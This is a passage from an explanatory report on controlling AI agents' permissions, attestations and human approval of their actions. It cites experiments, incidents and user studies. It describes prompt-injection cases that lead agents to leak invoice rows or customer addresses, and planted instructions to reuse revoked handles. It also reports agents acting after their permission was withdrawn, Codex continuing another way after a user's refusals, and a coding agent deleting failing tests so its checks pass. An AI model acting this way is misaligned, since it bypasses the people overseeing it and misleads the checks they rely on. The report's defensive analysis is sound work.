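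Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. In every run, PORTICO refused reuse of the permission after it should have ended, while the other version allowed it. A system without revocation was almost bound to allow reuse, so the test confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions. In a follow-up, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle for file changes, version control changes and network requests. The result was the same, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed.

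Agents completed less work under PORTICO. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 when they had a fixed list of permitted tools. When Santos-Grueiro removed the option to request more access, only about a fifth of the runs succeeded. In a smaller test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with revocation and all 42 without it. Some permissions had ended too early, and some agents did not ask for new ones.

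Most of these runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. On three further tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed everything with or without revocation. Stronger models may therefore lose less work, but three tasks are too few to tell. PORTICO also needs a written contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long these take to write.

Withdrawing a permission does not erase the information the agent obtained with it. A customer's address stays in the model's context after the case closes, and if the agent can still send email, it can send the address to someone.

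### How much an agent can do before its token expires

With a reusable token, the manager makes one decision and the agent can then issue every refund for the next 15 minutes. The refund service can check the signature, the amount and the time without contacting anyone. Setup takes some work because the agent needs authorisation from each provider it uses. South and colleagues compare this to setting up a new email program and signing in to each account in turn. An agent can skip part of this setup by presenting its delegation token directly, but the service then loses some assurance that the token is still current.

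The drawback of this saving is that an agent that goes wrong can keep doing damage until its token stops working. If the agent takes *r* actions a minute and its token has *T* minutes left when it goes wrong, it can take up to *rT* further actions. At 60 refunds a minute, a fresh fifteen-minute token allows 60 × 15 = 900 refunds. At up to £100 each, these could cost the retailer £90,000 unless another control, such as a limit on the total, stops the agent earlier.

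The retailer can shorten the token's life from fifteen minutes to one. Each token then allows at most 60 bad refunds, but the agent needs fifteen times as many tokens. Alternatively, the refund service can check whether someone has revoked the token. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent goes wrong as soon as it receives a fifteen-minute token and that a revocation is visible immediately.

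| When the service looks up revocation | Lookups in a normal 15 minutes | Bad refunds if the retailer revokes after 5 minutes | Bad refunds if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Once a minute | 15 | Up to 360 | 900 |
| Before every refund | 900 | 300 | 900 |

A lookup before every refund prevents 600 bad refunds compared with no lookups. With one lookup a minute, the service makes 15 lookups instead of 900 and lets through at most 60 more bad refunds. No lookup helps until somebody has noticed the problem and revoked the token, so the agent has a valid token for the first five minutes in every row. If nobody notices, only the expiry time stops the agent, and it won't if an automatic system keeps renewing the token.

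Revocation can also come too late to stop a refund that the service has already approved and queued. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a system that processes several requests at once either to put revocations and actions in a strict order or to check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

Expiry also depends only on time. A severe market disruption could remove the reason for trusting the trading agent that Shajari describes, but a token with ten minutes left would stay valid for all ten unless someone had arranged for it to be revoked when conditions changed.

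The formula counts actions, which is reasonable for refunds of similar size but a poor measure of harm when a single action can do most of the damage.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies by using tokens that the companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat agent. Drift, sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on a business's website, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that the attackers used compromised OAuth tokens for Drift to enter these Salesforce systems and take data.

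The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys that could give them access to other systems.

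Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", a figure often wrongly repeated as the number of victims. Neither the FBI's notice nor Google's advisory gives a confirmed total.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline in its incident report (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August with a stolen credential, and over the next few days listed the types of record, counted them and looked up the system's limits. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in bulk, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

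Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Checking for revocation before every request would not have protected Cloudflare's data, because nobody had revoked the tokens before the export.

A short expiry might have helped, since the attacker spent more than four days exploring before the export, but it would have had to cover every credential Drift held. The tokens that Salesloft revoked included refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the customer again. Whoever steals a refresh token can keep renewing access, however short-lived each access token is. An attacker who already knew the layout of the records could also have finished the export well within fifteen minutes, and the export would have counted as a single action under the formula above.

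A narrower scope looks like the better remedy. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which does not seem to require permission to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications the least access they need, restricting the network addresses from which they can connect, and watching for large exports. An address restriction would have dealt with the theft directly, because the attacker connected from rented cloud servers.

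Thieves took the chatbot's tokens and used them from their own machines, without involving its model, so the incident is not an example of an agent misbehaving. But Salesforce received valid tokens, as Railway's API did from the PocketOS agent, and in both cases the tokens allowed far more than the job seemed to need.

### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose the retailer has done everything well. The agent has its own identity, its token covers refunds of up to £100 to the original card, and the service checks for revocation before each payment. If a customer falsely claims that a working kettle is broken and the agent refunds £60, the refund still passes every check.

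Kaul and colleagues describe this gap formally. An attack of this kind succeeds when the service's check returns "valid" for an action *a* that is outside the set of actions the owner intends. The service checks the signature, scope, time and revocation status, all of which would be the same if the kettle really were broken. The manager signed the token at 14:00, before the customer's message arrived, so the token cannot contain a judgement about that customer's case.

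Adding a purpose to the token helps only a little. South and colleagues allow a delegation token to include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. The retailer's token could include "settle complaints about faulty goods". The refund service could then reject a request with no complaint attached, but it could not verify that the goods were faulty. An agent acting on a hidden instruction would also present the same token and stated purpose as one doing its job.

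Kaul and colleagues respond by adding two checks to the token's scope. One uses the owner's constitution, which might require a manager to review refunds during a sale or whenever the model's confidence is low. The other uses the service's description of what the action changes and whether it can be reversed. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three results, and a manager's approval cannot raise the token's £100 limit. These checks would catch some refunds that a token alone lets through, but only where somebody has written a suitable rule and the information it uses is true. Kaul and colleagues warn that an attacker might manipulate the model's confidence score, and AgentBound is not meant to stop prompt injection.

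## Independent evidence before a consequential action

To catch a false claim that a working kettle is broken, the refund service needs evidence from someone other than the customer or the agent. The warehouse could confirm that the kettle came back broken, or the courier could have a record of a damaged parcel. An attestation is a signed statement from an independent source that such a fact is true.

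*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring attestations for every action that an organisation designates as high-risk. The agent can plan freely but has no authority to execute those actions. Instead, it collects evidence and delivers it to a hub that applies a fixed policy. The paper provides a prototype and two worked examples, but does not measure harm prevented, work lost or time taken.

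### A software deployment, step by step

In one example, a coding agent has finished a feature and is ready to deploy it to production, the live system that customers use. The agent first declares this intent to the hub. The hub returns a random identifier, `int-7f3a`, and a list of the attestations it requires.

The agent then contacts three services, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. One runs the automated tests, one keeps the record of code reviews, and one scans for security vulnerabilities. Each signs its result with a private key that neither the agent nor the hub holds. The test service's attestation contains the service's name, the intent identifier and an expiry time of 12:05. It also contains two facts: the code passed its tests, and the coverage was 94.2%. Coverage is the percentage of the code that the tests exercise. The signature applies to all of these fields together, so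 nobody can alter one without invalidating it. When the agent submits the attestations, the hub makes four checks:

1. **Signature:** the hub verifies each signature against the public key it already holds for that source.
2. **Intent:** each attestation must contain the identifier `int-7f3a`.
3. **Freshness:** no attestation may have expired.
4. **Completeness:** all three attestations must be present.

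The hub then merges the verified facts and applies a Cedar policy. The policy requires passing tests with at least 80% coverage, approval from at least two reviewers, no unresolved review comments, and a scan that found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. If the code meets these requirements, the hub deploys it or gives the agent a narrow token to do so. The hub logs the decision with the signed evidence so an outsider can verify it later.

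Suppose the agent submits everything at 12:06. The test attestation expired a minute earlier, so the hub rejects the request, even though the tests passed and the other attestations are current. The agent has to collect a new test attestation. Or suppose it submits a security scan from another deployment that morning. The signature is genuine and the attestation may still be current, but it contains a different intent identifier, so the hub rejects it. If the agent replaces the old identifier with the new one, the signature check fails. In each case, the hub rejects the request before evaluating the policy.

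In the example, neither the test attestation nor the policy identifies the version of the code. Reviewers could approve one version, the agent could then change it, and the test service could pass the new version under the same intent. The hub would then combine approvals of the old code with test results for the new code. To prevent this, an implementation could put a hash of the code in the intent and in every attestation, and check that these hashes match the code being deployed.

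In a simpler design, the hub would query the three services directly. The hub would get more recent information, and the agent would not have to carry evidence. Signed attestations are more useful when the evidence comes from other organisations, or when outsiders need proof that the hub's operator did not invent it. A company that deploys its own code and trusts its own hub may not need them.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

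Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the hub can verify who signed an attestation but not whether the attested fact is true. This limit mattered in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, an open-source software project, all with valid attestations about how they were built.

According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, the attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later loaded. This code took a credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. The attestations named the correct builder, repository and workflow, so a policy that required the expected builder would have accepted the packages.

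The fault was in the build platform, which let one build affect another and gave the code it was building access to the signing credential. An oracle therefore has to keep its key, and preferably its inputs, where the agent can't access them. The inputs are harder to protect in the deployment example, because a coding agent may write the tests as well as the feature. If it deletes a failing test, the test service will truthfully attest that all tests passed. Checking the signature won't reveal the deletion, though the coverage requirement or the two reviewers may catch it.

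### The comparison with doctors and pharmacists

Salfeld-Nebgen bases the design on how institutions govern people with a lot of discretion, such as doctors, judges and financial officers. Institutions require evidence from separate authorities when these people act, rather than monitoring their reasoning. The main example is a US prescription for a controlled drug. The doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In the computational version, an AI agent collects an attestation of each of these three things.

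The analogy best supports the design on separation of duties, the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive transaction alone. A doctor cannot issue their own DEA registration, however honest or confident they are. The same restriction works on an agent because it does not depend on motives. Shajari agrees that software can reproduce separation of duties, but argues that other institutional safeguards have no simple equivalent. Agents have no careers or reputations to protect, and an organisation cannot assume that they will refrain from inappropriate actions they are technically allowed to take.

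Salfeld-Nebgen's policy would permit every opioid prescription that a doctor sells to healthy adults, provided the doctor's registration is valid, the patient records are in order and no drugs interact. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, also requires a legitimate medical purpose and an individual practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. It makes the prescriber responsible and gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility", so the pharmacist has to do more than confirm that the paperwork is valid.

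Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a doctor can follow the procedure for an illegitimate purpose, and considers this a risk for both institutions and agents. But institutions have a second defence, because the doctor and the pharmacist are personally answerable for the prescription. Since an agent is not personally answerable for its actions, the design needs a person or company to take on that responsibility.

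The closest real case is in Utah, where, since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of existing prescriptions. The pilot only partly tests the analogy, because it excludes controlled drugs and new prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that licensed practitioners should oversee refills. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision.

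Early results suggest that this judgement makes some difference. When the AI recommended a renewal, the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These figures don't measure patients' health. Still, the physicians judged case by case whether the evidence was sufficient, which a fixed policy would decide in advance.

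Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered making an independent health record compulsory, which is close to what Salfeld-Nebgen proposes. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office added that most US states already let pharmacists give some refills based on dispensing history alone. Institutions are evidently more willing to accept less evidence in order to widen access than Salfeld-Nebgen's account suggests.

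The memorandum also called for Doctronic to remove a clause saying it could not be held liable for malpractice. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

### When a fact changes after the check

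Suppose the code-review service signs its attestation at 12:00, a reviewer withdraws approval at 12:02 and the agent submits its evidence at 12:04. The attestation is valid until 12:05, so the hub deploys code that no longer has its approvals. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

An expiry time only limits the gap. With a five-minute expiry, the hub never relies on a signature more than five minutes old, but the evidence may be older, because the scanning service can sign at noon for a scan it ran last week. If the hub issues a token instead of deploying the code itself, the token also has to expire by the time the first attestation does, or the gap grows again. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a short expiry or another check immediately before the action.

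*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes fusing a check and the action that depends on it into one tool, which shortens the gap between them because the model does no reasoning in between. Together with rewritten prompts and monitoring for risky pairs of calls, this reduced the share of runs with a flaw caused by the gap from 12% to 8%, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Another process can still change the checked fact while the fused tool is running.

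Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes authorisation at the moment of commitment. The service that makes the change, such as the code repository, verifies the authority and writes the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing can happen in between. At that moment, the action needs a complete justification:

- a grant of permission that is still live;
- current versions of the facts on which the permission depends;
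- completion of any earlier steps it required;
- an exact match between the approved action and the requested one;
- a route to execution that nobody has cancelled.

A single justification has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. The first approval is still live, and the evidence for the second matches the current version. A program that checks the conditions separately could combine the two and go ahead, although the manager has no live approval for version 8. Santos-Grueiro requires ∃*J* ∀*s* (one justification *J* satisfies every condition *s*), but the faulty program checks only ∀*s* ∃*J* (each condition is satisfied by some justification).

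Mismatches between approvals and actions occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and another agent product, OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, a relevant fact changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved running it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

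Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs in a software library and publish the result. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test set-up withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval, without telling the agent. A release service published the code in all 12 runs when it checked only whether the repository had changed. The code passed its tests every time, so a test attestation would not have revealed the problem. A service that also checked the permission at the moment of publication blocked all 12. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a staging area, for which it had separate permission. The same service allowed all 12 publications when the permission was still in force.

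Another experiment tested whether agents would notice on their own that their permission, or a fact behind it, had changed. The change came partway through an office-style task in every run, and no check blocked unauthorised actions. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 per column, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised action. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

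| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

A notice worked very well for the three stronger models. Access to a status tool helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually used it. Even an agent that checks diligently can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check, so the service still has to check as well.

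The indivisible operation is harder to arrange when one organisation holds the approval and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues it, and the service making the change uses it up as it writes the change. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

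The expiry time has to suit the speed of the system. In a test with sixteen workers changing separate records through one client program, almost no actions finished within 100 milliseconds, but about 99% finished within a second. When each worker ran in its own program, over 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds, but the test excluded the time needed to collect evidence from outside organisations.

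A check at commitment catches only problems with the facts it covers. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested this with 10,302 proposed actions, of which 4,403 became invalid before they took effect. A check at the time of the proposal let all 4,403 through because they were still valid then. Checking both the action and its authority at commitment stopped every invalid action and kept all 5,899 valid ones. Checking only the action let through 61% of the invalid ones, and checking only the authority let through 39%. But on a separate set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers, Shu's full system let a quarter take effect, because some attacks involved facts it did not track, such as where data came from.

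### Harmful goals and routine actions

Even when evidence is true and current, it does not show what an agent is trying to achieve. For example, an attacker could redirect the coding agent to leak customer addresses through two deployments. The first adds the addresses to an internal report, and the second sends that report to an outside analytics company. Each change could pass its tests, satisfy two reviewers and contain no known vulnerability. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the model cannot stop an agent from pursuing a harmful goal through a series of legitimate steps, and suggests adding human review for new or unusual patterns.

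Salfeld-Nebgen also accepts that collecting several attestations takes too much time and engineering for high-volume routine work, and leaves each organisation to decide which actions justify it. For the £60 kettle, the retailer would have to pay for a return and make an honest customer wait for the warehouse to inspect it. Accepting some false claims may well be cheaper. Exporting the whole customer list is rare and irreversible, so waiting for a signed request from the department that needs the list would be much easier to justify.

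## Approval of actions by people

A signed request for the customer list would show that a department wants it, but someone still has to decide whether the retailer should export it. Several of the designs already described, including Faramesh and AADP, leave such decisions to a person. The agent pauses, a prompt describes the action, and the agent proceeds only if the person allows it. The prompt protects the retailer only if that person makes a real decision, which requires information, time, knowledge and the freedom to refuse.

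### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer has to know what the action will do. ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus ask for approval without giving any context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems. Showing the exact command can also leave the effect unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage, points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To judge the export, a reviewer at the retailer would need to see how many customers the file covers, which details it contains and who will receive it.

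*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Participants had read that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Because fixing a defect also takes time, these figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the missed defects.

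Beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that an employee who uses agents every day is not necessarily a good reviewer of their work. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether the code is sound. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code.

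A reviewer's freedom to refuse an action depends partly on their job. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said they would not read any of the agent's code if they had three hours left to deliver something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review output if they benefit from its approval. A support manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly would therefore be a bad choice to approve refunds.

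A refusal also has to have an effect. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, but the interviewee could not tell whether this complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "do not read my password file" still allows an agent to look for the password elsewhere, while "do not attempt anything that needs my password" rules that out.

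### Approval fatigue

Even a well-designed approval request competes with all the others for the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical checks on the same coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second may protect less, even though it looks stricter, because trivial requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. The paper's results on fatigue come from modelling, not observation. It also reports that people who labelled 125 agent actions by hand agreed only moderately on which were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some disagreement would remain even if every reviewer were fully alert.

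Practitioners report approval fatigue. One told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey may well overstate how careful people are.

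Reviewers can also become less attentive after an agent succeeds. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after one where the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and some defects were much harder to find than others, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the effect is real, reducing the number of approval prompts will not fully restore attention, because a reviewer can relax after a single good result.

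Users have found ways to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic describes two in Claude Code: a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that it needs to ask less often, and a setting that turns off every prompt. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, and adds that a sandbox protects the user only if somebody has configured it correctly.

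### The test with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports the largest test of human approval. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. Anthropic wanted to know whether it was at least as safe as a typical user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

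The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out all four outcomes:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. In these conditions, requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have added almost nothing, stopping 943 commands instead of 937.

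The testers' performance also declined with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but quick, careless testers may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted command at random. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

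These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, chose the test and published a result that supports its product decision. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with access to a live database. Anthropic gives no examples of the planted commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the same test, which matters because a check that refused everything would have caught all 1,053.

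The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. But their rate would have to be several times higher to close a gap of 75 percentage points. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

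### Approvals in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The settings users choose are more worrying. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

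Anthropic compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

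This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Developers with the most sensitive systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. The way sessions were selected could also distort the result. For example, if the safety systems flag automated sessions because the classifier blocked something, the automated group will contain many sessions where no harm occurred. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary use. The model's grades may also contain errors, and Anthropic does not report whether people checked them.

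The experiment and the production data have different flaws, but both favour the classifier over routine approval by a person. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

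### Approving a plan instead of each command

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently pay more attention to plans. A developer can compare a plan with the task they had in mind, whereas a single shell command may make sense only as part of a sequence. But the 39% does not measure how well people detect danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

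An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gave 248 people an agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Results improved when participants corrected faulty plans and fixed errors during execution. However, their involvement did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, because a wrong plan could look plausible. It also demanded a lot of mental effort and reduced their confidence, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. The study predates current models, which may produce fewer faulty plans, though those plans can still be convincing.

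A plan submitted for approval also leaves out details that matter. The retailer's agent might propose to look up the order, refund the customer and send an apology. The manager could approve this before the agent had set the refund amount or read a message with a hidden instruction. The approval therefore limits the agent only if another control keeps the agent to the plan, such as a policy that permits a refund on that order and nothing else.

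### Screens that show the combined effect

An approval prompt for a single action can mislead even when every detail in it is correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, but the file contains invoice rows that the user said not to send.

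The researchers designed an approval screen that repeats the user's original instruction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by a monitor rather than described by the agent. In their example, the reviewer sees a sentence above the buttons stating that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind this statement and see where evidence is missing. The screen does not label the action a violation.

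One study compared four screens by testing each on 20 volunteers, 80 in all. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
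| User's instruction and a full log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers facts that the ordinary prompt left out. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either screen, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps. With better information, reviewers also refused a few more harmless requests and took about twice as long as with the short description.

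In a test where half of all requests were harmful, even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may become less attentive when violations are rare, as they would be in most workplaces. The screen also depends on its monitor, which correctly identified 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, so some would never have appeared in the reviewer's summary. When the monitor could block actions with no person involved, harmful effects by one small open model fell from 52 to 6 in 120 hostile runs. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, because those need judgement.

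### Rules that users write in advance

People who are too busy to judge each request well could decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass during a trip or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested (overreach).

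Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
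|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, participants who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

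Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with a necessary task. But participants could not know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private data.

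Overreach is not always harmful. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they found it useful. The simulation did not put participants' own money or messages at risk. Participants who wrote rules saw overreach prompts only in categories they had set to "ask", so the 66.8% does not show that writing rules makes people more permissive. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, but the result was similar among those from the original random assignment.

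Developers often make the opposite mistake and write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered everything run through Python or another interpreter, which in practice allows almost any action. Software could learn narrower rules from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. Software that learned from such approvals would turn the user's least careful decisions into lasting rules.

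### Which approvals are worth keeping

Approval of individual commands has the weakest support. Users receive too many prompts, the text often hides what the command will do, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Reviewing a plan gives a person a better chance to correct a misunderstanding before work starts. Rules set in advance, such as "never read private messages", can help if they are narrow and give a definite answer.

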